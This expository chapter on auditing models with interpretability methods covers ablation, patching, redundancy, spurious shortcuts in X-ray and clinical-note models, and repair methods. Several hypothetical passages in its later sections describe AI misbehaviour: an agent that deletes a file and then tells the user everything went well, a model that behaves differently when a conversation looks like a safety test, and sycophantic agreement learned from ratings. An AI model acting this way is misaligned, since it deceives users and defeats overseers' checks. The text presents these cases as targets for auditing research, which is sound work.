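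Ablation tests a component, but the auditor has to decide what to put in its place. Zero seems neutral and often isn't. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how language models judge statements true or false, and measured ablations on a common scale. If a neuron has the value *a* on a true statement and *a*′ on a matching false one, setting it to *v* gives the dose

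*λ* = (2*v* − *a* − *a*′) / (*a* − *a*′)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron at its value on the true statement, 0 removes the difference between true and false by setting it halfway between the two values, and −1 gives it its value on the false statement. Two researchers who both set a neuron to zero may have applied very different doses. If the neuron's values on the true and false statements are 6 and 2, zero is a dose of −2, which overshoots the false value. If they are 1 and −3, zero is a dose of 0.5, which moves the neuron only a quarter of the way to the false value.

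Activation patching avoids arbitrary values by copying activations from one run of the model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the method with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component with the saved values. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about the landmark. Copying from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead show where the model represents the language. Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts, so it misses components that do the same work for both.

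The direction of copying also determines what the test measures. For the drain detector, an auditor could take a scan with a drain and a copy of it with the drain erased. Copying a component's activations from the erased scan into the original tests whether the component is necessary for the diagnosis. Copying them in the other direction tests whether they are enough to restore the diagnosis.

### How redundancy hides a dependence

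Suppose two components, A and B, each equal 1 when a drain is in view and 0 otherwise, and the model's score for a collapsed lung is A + B, capped at 1.

| Test | A | B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan with a drain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablate A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablate B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ablate both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Erase the drain from the scan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Erase the drain, copy A from the original | 1 | 0 | 1 |

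The score depends entirely on the drain, but an auditor who ablated A and B one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Ablating both would reveal the dependence, as would erasing the drain from the scan, or copying A's value from the original scan into the model's run on the erased one. If the score were A × B instead, ablating either component would reduce it to zero, but copying A alone into the run on the erased scan would not change it. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore treat the two directions of patching as different tests that cannot replace each other.

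Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, compares redundant causes in a network to two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same time. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so removing one at a time suggests that neither broke it. Testing every combination of components would solve this but quickly becomes impractical, since a network with 144 components has 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Mueller recommends activating components that are normally inactive as well as ablating active ones, because a redundant cause can still produce the effect by itself.

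GPT-2 small, an early language model, has a well-documented case of redundancy. After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", it prefers "Mary" to "John". Three attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in the input, contribute much of this preference. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that ablating all three reduces the preference by only 0.28 from 2.57, or 11%, because eight other heads compensate. Ablating all eleven together does 1.9 times as much damage as the total from ablating each one individually.

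Gong and colleagues look for such backups by ablating each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, then ranking the heads by how much their effect grows. In the drain example, ablating B has no effect while A is present but changes the score by 1 after A is removed, whereas ablating an irrelevant component has no effect either time. In GPT-2 small, this ranking separated the eight known backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. But the auditor must already know which heads are the main ones. When the researchers instead removed other groups of three heads, with similar damage to the model, the AUC fell to about 0.40, which is below chance.

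An auditor can test for redundancy, and it isn't always there. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit that four models use for the concept of animacy and searched again for a replacement. It found almost nothing, though the search could have missed a backup spread over very many connections.

Compensation is also usually incomplete. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers ablate one attention layer, a later one appears to compensate. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the later layer recovered about 70% of the lost effect, which leaves about 30% for an auditor to detect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that repair was also incomplete when single heads were ablated, across several models. Mueller added in 2024 that nobody had yet found a group of components in a large language model that were all fully redundant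 at the same time. Components' effects usually add up, so removing one still has a measurable effect.

### A head that attends to corner text

In October 2026, Muhumuza and Kalenzi reported a shortcut in chest X-ray models in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*. They believe that redundancy prevents any test of the model's output from detecting it. They examined a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches (196 here) and uses attention heads to combine information from them. On the first X-ray they examined, one of the model's 144 heads gave 34.6% of its attention to a single corner patch containing text, while no other head gave more than 12.4% to any patch.

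An image counted as affected if the head attended more than twice as strongly to the top left corner as to the centre. This was true of 62% of 200 X-rays from a Covid-19 collection and 79% of 200 from the US National Institutes of Health. Two other vision transformers had similar heads.

The researchers then used software to paint over the corner with realistic tissue texture. In the affected images, the head's attention to the lungs rose 1.52-fold on average, while in the others it hardly changed (0.99-fold). This is good evidence that the head responds to what is in the corner. The rise in lung attention is less impressive, because a head's attention always adds up to 100%, so any attention that leaves the corner must go elsewhere. The head also may not respond to text as such. When the researchers covered the corner with a plain grey square, attention to the corner increased, and they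 describe the head as a detector of contrast in corners.

The model had learned from everyday photographs and could not diagnose anything, so the researchers tested the effect on diagnoses in two publicly available classifiers that other people had trained on X-rays. They ablated the head with the same number in each classifier, and in one they ablated two more heads along with it.

| Classifier | Heads ablated | Diagnosis changed, affected images | Diagnosis changed, other images | *p* |
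|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five classes | 1 | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.340 |
| Pneumonia only | 1 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.435 |
| Five classes | 3 | 9.8% | 11.7% | 0.532 |

The *p* value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large between the two groups of images if there were no real difference. It was above the conventional threshold of 0.05, so the ablations had no detectable effect specific to the affected images.

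Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that many components encode the text, so removing any few of them leaves the shortcut intact. They call the shortcut completely invisible to output tests and argue that only examining the model's internals can find it. A simpler explanation is that these classifiers do not rely on the text, even if a head responds to it.

The ablations can't distinguish between these explanations, because both would produce the same result. The researchers argue that ablating three heads rules out a weak signal, since it changed twice as many diagnoses as ablating one. But the extra changes were no more common in the affected images, and the paper doesn't test whether ablating three random heads would have changed just as many diagnoses. The two additional heads were also doubtful candidates. The researchers chose them because their attention was narrowly focused, not because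 they responded to text, and neither gave more than about 9% of its attention to any one patch.

The researchers may also have ablated the wrong head. They found that the habit persisted when they trained the original model further on 200 X-rays, but they report no such check for the two classifiers. A head's number refers to the same head only in models that started from the same weights. The corner head was in a different layer in one of the other vision transformers they examined.

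Editing the image would avoid most of these difficulties. Painting over the text removes it for every component that encodes it, just as erasing the drain in the example reduces the score to zero even though ablating A does not. Muhumuza and Kalenzi painted over the corner of all 200 images, but they measured only where the head's attention went and never compared diagnoses with and without the text. They therefore have no evidence that either classifier relies on the text. Their claim that output tests cannot detect the shortcut is also unsupported, because they did not run this comparison, the output test most likely to detect it.

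Researchers could test whether each classifier relies on the text by running it on the original and edited images and comparing the predicted probabilities, which can reveal shifts too small to change a diagnosis. They would also have to paint over equally large areas without text to measure the effect of the painting itself. If removing the text changed the predictions and painting elsewhere did not, that would show that the classifier relies on the text. The failed ablations would then suggest that other parts of the model also process the text or that the researchers ablated the wrong heads. They could look for the parts they missed with a search like that of Gong and colleagues.

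If removing the text changed nothing, the classifier might still be using it to recognise the hospital, because the image itself could contain another cue, such as its sharpness, that works equally well. Researchers could check this by pasting one hospital's text onto scans from another, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the letters. If the predictions still didn't change, the simpler explanation, that the classifier doesn't use the text, would be much more plausible. Researchers could also plant a shortcut by training a classifier on scans where the text reveals the diagnosis, then check whether ablating the corner head exposes this known reliance.

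Muhumuza and Kalenzi propose a different experiment as definitive. They would train matching models on X-rays with and without annotations to see whether the annotations reinforce the habit. Their evidence for reinforcement is weak, since full training on X-rays raised the number of affected images only from 123 to 125, and the average ratio of corner to lung attention fell. A head with no influence on the diagnosis would probably also have changed little, because training mainly changes what affects the answer.

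Because the head already responds to corner text, it could still become a shortcut if a hospital trained the model further on scans whose text predicts disease. An auditor could reasonably report it as a risk to watch, but not as a fault in the classifiers tested.

### Harder cases in general models

Painting out the text in an image is a strong test of whether a model uses it, because the suspected cue can be removed directly. An auditor who suspects that a language model pursues a hidden goal has nothing comparable to erase from the prompt, and signs that a conversation is a test may be too spread out to remove. Auditors of general models therefore rely more on interventions inside the model, which can fail when other parts of the model do the same job as the part being changed.

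Compensation may also work differently from what the word "backup" suggests. Ahmad and colleagues found one or two neurons in each of four language models that carried slightly more than half of the preference for the right verdict on a statement. They changed these core neurons by different doses and measured how much other neurons and internal directions contributed to the verdict. For 68 of 81, the contribution *E* followed a straight line,

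*E* = *own* + *γλ*

where *own* is the contribution when the core neurons no longer distinguish true from false. In 52 of the 68 cases *γ* was negative. If *own* is 1 and *γ* is −3, the contribution is −2 in the intact model, so the neuron works against the right verdict. At a dose of 0 it is +1, and the neuron supports it. Someone who only compared the model before and after an ablation would think that a backup had switched on, when a constant opposition had simply lost what it opposed.

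Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at doses in between fairly well. Seven of the ten heads that the researchers could test in the GPT-2 name task also followed the pattern, although Gong and colleagues describe the backups in that task as dormant. If the pattern were general, auditors could correct for the predictable response by testing several doses. So far the evidence comes from simple tasks, and the researchers selected the neurons and directions in the four larger models for their connection to words about truth.

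Long answers also make a general model harder to test. The name task has two prompts that differ in one respect and a simple score, the model's preference for one word over another. There is no such pair of prompts or score for testing whether a model misleads a user over a long conversation. An ablation that changes an early word also changes the text that every later word depends on, so the auditor can't easily separate the direct effect of ablating the component from the effect of the altered text.

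Results don't carry over well between models either. Ahmad and colleagues found the core neurons in different layers in each of their four models, so an auditor would have to find them again every time. The search method transferred better. Gong and colleagues used theirs on eight other models from six families, and in all eight the heads it added to incomplete circuits were better than random additions. Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention that steers one model may fail on another, and that one developed on particular examples often works less well on related tasks, so even a correct account of a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour.

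By one estimate, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once. The unexplained part matters most when an auditor wants to report that something is absent. If an analysis covers 30% of a model's computation and finds no mechanism for deception, one may still exist in the other 70%. Barez and colleagues recommend stating what the search covered, for instance by reporting that it found no such circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores.

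### Claims that others can check

An auditor's client can't repeat the whole investigation, so the evidence must be in a form that others can check. Barez and colleagues propose standard scores for this. A necessity score is the share of the behaviour that disappears when the auditor ablates the components (11% for the three heads in GPT-2 small). A sufficiency score is the share that remains when only those components work normally. A specificity score compares the effect on that behaviour with the effects on other behaviours. They also recommend repeating the necessity and sufficiency tests on the same number of randomly chosen components, the comparison missing from the X-ray study.

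A circuit can also depend on the examples that researchers happened to use. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, rerun the search for a circuit on many random subsets of the examples and keep only the components that nearly all runs agree on. If each run drops every example with probability *q*, and more than a share *τ* of runs must agree, the decision about a component provably stays the same under up to

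*r* = log(1.5 − *τ*) / log *q*

changes to the examples, rounded down. With *q* = 0.9 and *τ* = 0.95, that is five additions, removals or replacements. The proof assumes that the agreement rate is known exactly, so in practice the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence. In an image classifier, the method kept a neuron for teeth in the circuit for "African crocodile" and dropped one for birds. Circuits found this way were smaller and worked better on unfamiliar kinds of image.

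A feature that appears consistently across training runs can still be a shortcut. If nearly every collapsed lung in the training examples comes with a chest drain, a neuron that detects drains will appear in nearly every run and pass a stability test.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), which shares several contributors with the Barez survey, proposes that the field review its claims continuously. Researchers would use a public platform to post replications, failed attempts and criticisms that would not fill a paper. The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines and revise them as methods change. Software would record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on, and alert people following the claim if one of them turned out to be false. To support the proposal, the paper cites two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory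 accounts of how small networks learn a type of algebra. A third study later showed that both were partly right.

One worked example is a hypothetical study of a model that reads short descriptions of patients and flags possible heart attacks. The study uses activation patching to identify the components responsible, and an auditor can reproduce its results. But it measures success only by the probability of the answer "urgent", which can rise because an irrelevant third answer has become less likely. Suppose "urgent" and "not urgent" each have a raw score of 2, and all other answers, treated as one, have a score of 3. The probability of "urgent" is then 21%. If patching a component lowers the third score to 0, that probability rises to 47%, although "urgent" is still no more likely than "not urgent". When the auditor compares the scores of the two answers directly, several supposedly important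 components have little effect or the opposite effect, and the study's main claim fails.

Lan and colleagues answer the objection that practical success is proof enough by noting that someone still has to define success and test it under realistic conditions. They want the guidelines to be minimal and open to revision so that they don't stifle new methods, and they warn that passing a checklist does not prove quality. The platform's weak point is participation, since it depends on researchers doing unglamorous checking, and Lan and colleagues had not yet recruited any users when they published the proposal. It also cannot make developers submit evidence.

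One of their draft guidelines is to check whether the measurement matches the hypothesis. A reviewer applying it to the X-ray study could have asked for the missing comparison of diagnoses.

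## Deciding which features a model should not use

If erasing a chest drain from a scan changes a model's diagnosis, the diagnosis depends on the drain. Whether that is a fault depends on what the model is meant to detect. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, trained chest X-ray classifiers for 13 findings, including collapsed lungs and support devices such as tubes. A model should use a drain to detect a support device but not to diagnose a collapsed lung, because a drain is a sign of treatment. A radiologist knows this, but nothing in the model's activations marks the drain as a sign of treatment.

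### Where the judgement comes from in a narrow field

Anatomy is the simplest basis for deciding which features a model should not use. Pneumonia affects the lungs, so the metal marker that technicians include in a chest X-ray can't be evidence of it, however well the marker predicts the label.

The physics of the sensor can also rule out a feature. When X-rays enter through the chest, the heart lies further from the detector and casts a larger shadow than when they enter through the back. Staff often take these front-to-back images of patients who are too ill to stand. A model that predicts disease from the size of the heart's shadow may therefore be responding partly to how staff took the image. Someone who knows the geometry can check this by comparing only images taken in the same direction.

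*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) cites a study that predicted high blood pressure from data that included drugs for high blood pressure. Doctors prescribe those drugs after the diagnosis, so a model would not have this information for a new patient. This is an example of leakage, in which the data contain clues that would not be available in real use. Kapoor and Narayanan found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 329 papers. They divided other kinds of leakage into subtypes but did not divide illegitimate features, because whether a feature is legitimate depends on the problem and judging it requires knowledge of the field.

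Experts also need a standard to judge by, and researchers use several. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) examined 287 papers and found that only 4% used the statistical definition, under which a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. More often, researchers objected that a feature would not generalise to new data (44% of papers), was irrelevant to the task (36%), was harmful (28%) or was something a human would not use (18%). Some papers gave several reasons.

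All four objections apply to the metal marker, but in other cases only some of them do. The only objection to a real sign of disease that no radiologist has noticed is that a human would not use it. Abusive messages often mention minority groups, so an abuse detector that uses these mentions may generalise well, but it will also flag harmless messages that contain the word "gay". An auditor who calls a feature spurious should state which standard they are applying, because the client may hold a different one.

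### What a faithful explanation leaves open

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that better explanations cannot replace this outside knowledge. They are criticising scientists who explain an accurate model and treat the result as a discovery about nature, but much of the argument applies to auditors too. It concerns a chain of two approximations:

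*f* ← *h* ← *g*

Here *f* is the real phenomenon, such as how a disease relates to what a scan shows. The model *h* approximates *f*, and the explanation *g* describes *h*. Researchers test reliability by comparing the model's predictions with actual outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither comparison examines how the disease produces its signs, so even perfect results on both would not show whether a feature the model uses has anything to do with the disease.

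The first of Oh and Jin's three cases is the Covid-19 detectors of DeGrave and colleagues, which relied partly on the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. Suppose a heat map assigns 6 points to such a letter and 3 to a cloudy area in the lung. Both numbers may be correct shares of the same score. To call the letter a shortcut, someone has to know what it is and how the researchers collected the scans. Tests at other hospitals also exposed the detectors' problem.

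The second case is a shortcut that works everywhere. Suppose that in every hospital available for testing, patients with a disease lie in one position and patients without it lie in another. A model that uses only the position will then make the same predictions as a model that uses the lungs' appearance, and get the same scores. Testing at another hospital can distinguish the models only if position and disease don't match there, in which case the position model fails and the shortcut no longer works everywhere.

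A single patient who has the disease but is scanned in the position typical of healthy patients would show whether the model relies on position or on signs of disease. By assumption, no such patient appears in the data, so the researchers have to find or create one. They could edit a scan to add signs of disease without changing the position, which requires knowing what the disease looks like, or find a ward that images everyone in the same position, which requires knowing where the correlation between position and disease will break.

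In the third case, the model uses no shortcut and is right about every possible patient. It could still reach its answers by steps that don't match how the disease works, just as two programs can sort the same list by different methods. Even a perfectly accurate description of the model would then be wrong about the disease.

One reply is to allow only models whose parts follow the known causes of the disease. Oh and Jin accept that this can keep a model from relying on shortcuts such as the patient's position. But the developers put that knowledge into the design, so they did not learn it from the explanation. The design also does not specify how the model carries out each step.

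The main point holds, and it applies to SAE features and circuits as much as to heat maps, since all of them describe the model. However, the claim that nobody can tell apart the two models in the second case is true only of tests that score predictions. With a faithful explanation of each model, an expert could see how they differ and judge which is sound, which is a strong reason to use interpretability in audits. In practice, the explanations may not be faithful enough. A patient's position affects the whole image, and heat maps did badly on a similarly diffuse cue, the blurred background, in the planted-shortcut tests.

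The second case also assumes a correlation with no exceptions. Most real correlations have some, such as the 40 untreated patients in the drain example, and a few labelled exceptions can be enough to distinguish two models. The third case should worry scientists more than auditors, because a diagnostic model that was right about every future patient would be safe to use whatever its mechanism. But no finite test can show that a model is that accurate, so auditors still have reason to examine the mechanism.

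Experts therefore judge the feature and design the edit that tests for it. They can be wrong, since a feature that no textbook mentions may be an artefact or an unknown sign of disease. Oh and Jin accept that an explanation can suggest a hypothesis about nature if theory or other evidence supports it. An auditor should investigate an unfamiliar feature before calling it a fault.

### A rule about what was known at the time

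In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) studied a model that reads hospital notes about patients who have had planned spinal surgery and predicts whether they will go home the day after the operation. The model is supposed to use only information from before the decision to discharge the patient, so timing determines which evidence is forbidden. The data covered 1,956 hospital stays at one academic medical centre, and 438 of them ended the day after surgery.

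Filtering the notes by date was not enough to enforce the rule. Notes from the day of surgery contained phrases such as "anticipate discharge tomorrow", which record a plan the staff have already made. The researchers first trained BioClinicalBERT, a language model adapted to medical text, on the unedited notes. They then applied SHAP, a method that estimates how much a word contributes to a prediction by averaging the effect of including it with different combinations of other words. They flagged words that had high SHAP scores and appeared on a prepared list, which included "discharge", "dc", "home" and "tomorrow". They masked the flagged words in the training notes, but not in the test notes, and trained a second model in the same way.

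| Measure | Trained on original notes | Trained on masked notes |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Next-day discharges that the model found | 68% | 57% |
| Predicted next-day discharges that were correct | 61% | 66% |
| Brier score (average squared error of the predicted probabilities) | 0.093 | 0.071 |

For every 100 patients who went home the next day, the first model found 68 and raised about 43 false alarms, while the second found 57 and raised about 29. The second model predicted next-day discharge less often and its probabilities were more accurate, as one would expect if it relied less on the forbidden words. But Cho and colleagues did not train a model with random words masked, so they can't rule out that masking any words would have had the same effect. A more direct test would be to delete "tomorrow" from the test notes and compare how much each model's predictions change.

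The rule is also hard to apply. In the paper's example, masking removes "tomorrow" from "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled" but leaves "home", and the remaining words still suggest the plan. The date filter may also have introduced a leak. For patients who left the day after surgery, the researchers kept only notes from the day of surgery. For longer stays, they removed notes from the day before discharge onwards, so a patient who left on the fifth day could still have notes from the third. Any sign that a note was written on the third day would reveal a long stay, and masking words about discharge would not remove it. The model read at most 512 tokens per patient, which may have cut off many of these later notes.

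Whether the model should use the surgeon's plan depends on who uses the prediction. A manager who needs to know how many beds will be free tomorrow would want the model to use it. But a surgeon who wants advice on whether a patient is ready to leave would only get their own plan back. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that some of the language they targeted may reflect legitimate clinical planning.

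### Race in chest X-rays

Experts sometimes can't see the feature they have to judge. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to identify patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task radiologists generally considered almost impossible. The networks reached AUCs between 0.91 and 0.98 on chest X-rays from other hospitals.

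Gichoya and colleagues tested many possible explanations for how the networks predicted race. Body mass index alone predicted it with an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build reached 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the images, which include bone, hardly reduced the networks' performance. Filtering the images until radiologists could no longer recognise them as X-rays also had little effect. In most cases, the networks could predict race from one ninth of the image. The researchers could not isolate any feature responsible, so an auditor would have no specific feature to erase.

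Later studies have found some of the cues. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites work that predicted race from only the number of pixels at each brightness, and other work that identified the direction of the X-rays as a major contributor. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), a panel of experts described visual differences that a model associated with race, such as more conspicuous bones and lower collarbones. The panel warned that social factors might explain some of its findings. *RadDiff* (2026) attributes race prediction largely to non-biological factors such as how staff take the images. Those factors may not explain everything, since Gichoya and colleagues' networks also predicted race well when the scans came from a single hospital or a single type of machine.

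If a network can be trained to identify race from X-rays, the images contain information about race, but a disease model may not use it. Sutariya and Petersen probed a disease model for race and got an AUC of only 0.64. Cropping the images to the lungs reduced the AUC from 0.62 to 0.59 on another hospital's scans, with almost no loss of diagnostic accuracy. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI* found that models encoding race more strongly also tended to have larger racial gaps in how often they missed fluid around the lung (correlation 0.71), but that doesn't show that the models used race to make their diagnoses.

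Lotfinia and colleagues tested 117 models for differences between racial groups within each of two hospitals. No model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks scans, differed significantly between groups at either hospital. But the false alarm rate differed significantly for 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false alarms per 100 scans without the finding at the first hospital and 6 at the second.

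Both results can be true at once. Suppose that in one group, two healthy patients score 0.2 and 0.4 and two sick patients score 0.6 and 0.8, and that every score in a second group is 0.2 higher. Within each group, the model scores every sick patient above every healthy one. But with a cut-off of 0.5, it flags neither healthy patient in the first group and one of the two in the second.

The researchers found the same pattern when a network with random weights processed the images, so the pattern doesn't require a network that has learned to represent race. They did not identify the cause, and their tests could have missed moderate differences in ranking because some groups were small. Still, hospitals can measure the gap in false alarms, and perhaps reduce it by adjusting the cut-off, without knowing which feature produces it. Gichoya and colleagues recommended auditing performance by race,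 sex and age.

Whether a model should use such information is a separate question. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI* notes that sex directly causes differences in breast cancer risk, so removing all reliance on it would be a mistake. Race may be related to disease indirectly, for instance through poverty, and the paper leaves deployers to decide whether a model may use race as a proxy for such causes. Medical knowledge can inform that decision, but the decision also involves a judgement about fairness.

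### When each request sets a new task

Bell and Wang point out that nobody can judge whether a feature is relevant without a clear specification of the task. The developers of an X-ray classifier specify the task before training, whereas users of a general model set a new one with every request.

Suppose a user writes "I think this contract is void" and asks whether it is. The user's opinion should not affect the verdict, but it may properly shape the explanation, since a good answer might explain why the user's reasoning is mistaken. If the user instead asks for help arguing that the contract is void, the opinion defines the task. An auditor who ablated a feature representing the user's opinion and saw the answer change would therefore not yet know whether the model had a fault.

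Signs of a test are also something a model should use in some decisions but not in others. A model that helps a programmer check payment software should notice when it is working in a test environment and use fake card numbers there. But when a model refuses a dangerous request, its only reason should not be that the conversation looks like a safety test.

For the X-ray classifiers, a radiologist could in principle mark which features should not be used, in a table with a row for each known feature and a column for each of the 13 findings. For a general model, the table would need a column for every possible request. A lawyer could fill in the column for the contract and a programmer could fill in the one for the payment software, but no expert could complete the whole table. Developers could delegate the work to an AI agent that judges which features are spurious, but the agent would need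 the same knowledge of each task.

General models may also learn shortcuts like the one in Oh and Jin's second case. If developers train a model on ratings from people who prefer answers that agree with them, agreement will predict a high rating in every group of such people, so collecting more of their ratings would not expose the shortcut. Auditors would need to ask questions with known answers and vary only the user's stated opinion.

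### Whether written rules could replace the expert

The best reply is that auditors don't need the whole table. Developers can write down how a model should behave, and auditors can focus on a few serious violations, such as deception. The discharge study shows why this approach is appealing, since one rule about time gave the researchers a reason to exclude many words without judging every medical term in the notes.

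Such rules are easiest to check when they name something that must not change an answer. For example, to check that a user's opinion doesn't change a factual verdict, an auditor can write pairs of prompts that differ only in that opinion. If the verdicts differ, the model has broken the rule, whichever internal features were responsible. The auditor can then use interpretability to find how the opinion affected the verdict and whether the same mechanism is active in other requests. It is harder to check this way that signs of a test don't change an answer, because such signs are hard to remove from a prompt.

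Deception is harder still to identify from a single feature. A feature that is active when a model lies might also be active when it summarises a novel about a fraudster, warns a user about a scam or plays a bluffing game. To call a statement deceptive, an auditor needs evidence that the model represents the statement as false and presents it as true to someone who may rely on it. Some cases are clear enough to test. If an agent deletes a file by mistake and then tells the user that everything went well, the auditor can compare its report with the log. A probe could show whether the model's activations still contained information about the deletion when it wrote the report, and an intervention could test whether that information affected the wording.

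Written rules can conflict, as when a model has to be open with one person and keep another's information confidential. The developer also usually writes the rules, so an audit against them shows only that the model meets the developer's standard. Someone else has to judge whether that standard is acceptable.

A short list of serious violations also leaves out ordinary shortcuts. Bell and Wang mention an Amazon recruitment tool that ranked women's applications lower because most of the CVs it had learned from came from men. A general model could learn a similar bias without deceiving anyone. But if a company uses a general model only to screen applications, the task is narrow again, and employment specialists could judge whether the model should use the features that affect its rankings, much as a radiologist can judge whether a model should use a drain.

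## Repairing a shortcut in chest X-ray models and in language models

A repair also tests the diagnosis that led to it. If the drain detector fails because it relies on drains, removing that reliance should help it find the 40 patients who have a collapsed lung but no drain, all of whom it misses. Suppose a repaired model classifies about 85% of the patients in every group correctly. It finds 34 of the 40, but its overall accuracy falls from 92% to 85% because it no longer uses drains to classify the other patients. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would reject this repair. If the repaired model still missed all 40, either the auditor blamed the wrong feature or the repair did not remove the model's reliance on it.

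### Five repair methods compared

Delzer and Bender tested five repair methods, under deliberately hard conditions, on image classifiers that had each learned a known shortcut. Most of the classifiers learned from only 800 pictures, and in the most extreme versions of the data the shortcut matched the right answer 98% of the time. That left eight training pictures per class where the shortcut did not match, and two more per class for choosing among repaired models.

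In an artificial task, the classifier had to judge the brightness of a small square, and the shortcut was the brightness of the background. Two tasks used photographs of celebrities. In one, the classifier had to recognise smiles, and the shortcut was a bold or faint watermark. In the other, it had to recognise blond hair, and the shortcut was the person's sex. The two medical tasks were detecting cancer on tissue slides, with a hospital's colour cast as the shortcut, and judging the maturity of ovarian follicles, with their size as the shortcut. The follicle data already contained the correlation between size and maturity, but the researchers created or strengthened the correlations in the other four tasks.

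Two of the methods rebalance the training. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, using equal numbers of pictures with and without the shortcut from each class. Group DRO retrains the whole network and gives more weight to the groups where it makes the most errors. Two other methods, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, first find a direction in the network's activations that represents the shortcut. P-ClArC removes the component along that direction from every picture's activations, while RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to it.

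Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) makes new training pictures instead. A generator alters a picture slightly until the classifier's output changes, and a teacher judges whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the altered picture to the training data with its original label. For the drain detector, the generator might erase the drain from a scan. The detector's output would change to "clear", a radiologist would say that the lung is still collapsed, and CFKD would add the scan to the training data as an example of a collapsed lung without a drain.

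The table shows worst-group accuracy for the most extreme version of each task (the follicle data had only one version). The researchers gave correct shortcut labels to the methods that needed them.

| Task | Before repair | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 37.3% | 53.6% | 88.3% |
| Smiles | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 27.6% | 32.6% | 51.2% |
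| Blond hair | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 38.8% | 55.8% | 52.1% |
| Cancer in tissue | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 68.7% | 45.9% |
| Maturity of follicles | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Most repairs improved results for the groups on which the classifiers had done badly, which supports the diagnosis. But many of the repaired classifiers scored no better on their worst group than guessing would, which is about 50% because each task had two possible answers.

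CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets. Delzer and Bender had helped to develop it, and their set-up put DFR at a disadvantage. For most tasks DFR had only 32 pictures to learn from, and the classifiers usually got all of them right already, so there was little left to correct. CFKD failed on a second version of the tissue task, where worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The researchers could not work out why, because they lacked the expertise in tissue needed to judge the altered slides.

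CFKD doesn't need labels for the shortcut, but it needs a teacher that isn't misled by it. In these experiments, the teacher was a second network trained on balanced data. A human expert in that role would have had to judge about 4,000 altered pictures for each dataset of 1,000.

### When nobody has labelled the shortcut

The other four methods need labels showing which pictures contain the shortcut, at least for a sample. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the tests with labels from the procedure that had exposed the horse tags by grouping similar heat maps. The procedure produced no usable labels for four of the nine datasets. Its labels were almost perfect for background brightness, but in the smile task only 20% of the 30 pictures it assigned to the group of unsmiling faces with a bold watermark belonged there.

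Even these labels required a lot of human help. Clustering software almost never divided the pictures usefully, so the researchers drew the groups by hand on plots, knowing which shortcut they were looking for. They doubt that someone without that knowledge would get the same results. Sometimes the procedure grouped pictures by something else, such as a black bar across some tissue slides or the background colour of the portraits. These may have been additional shortcuts, but the researchers had no labels to check this with.

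Poor labels harmed RR-ClArC most. Its worst-group accuracy fell from 32.6% to 12.6% on the smile task and from 66.7% to 45.8% on the follicle task, where the repaired model was slightly worse than the original.

One reason is that researchers also use the labels to choose among repaired models. RR-ClArC has many settings, and researchers pick the version that does best on validation pictures. When a group has only two such pictures, accuracy on it can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so a bad model can rank first by luck. In the smile task, one of the 20 highest-ranked models would have done about as well as the best model with correct labels, but the researchers chose a worse one because validation pictures were mislabelled.

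*MIMM-X* (2025) has a similar limitation. It removes several known shortcuts from chest X-ray classifiers at once, such as a correlation between the patient's sex and fluid around the lung, but leaves automatic discovery of unknown shortcuts to future work.

### A penalty for relying on a concept

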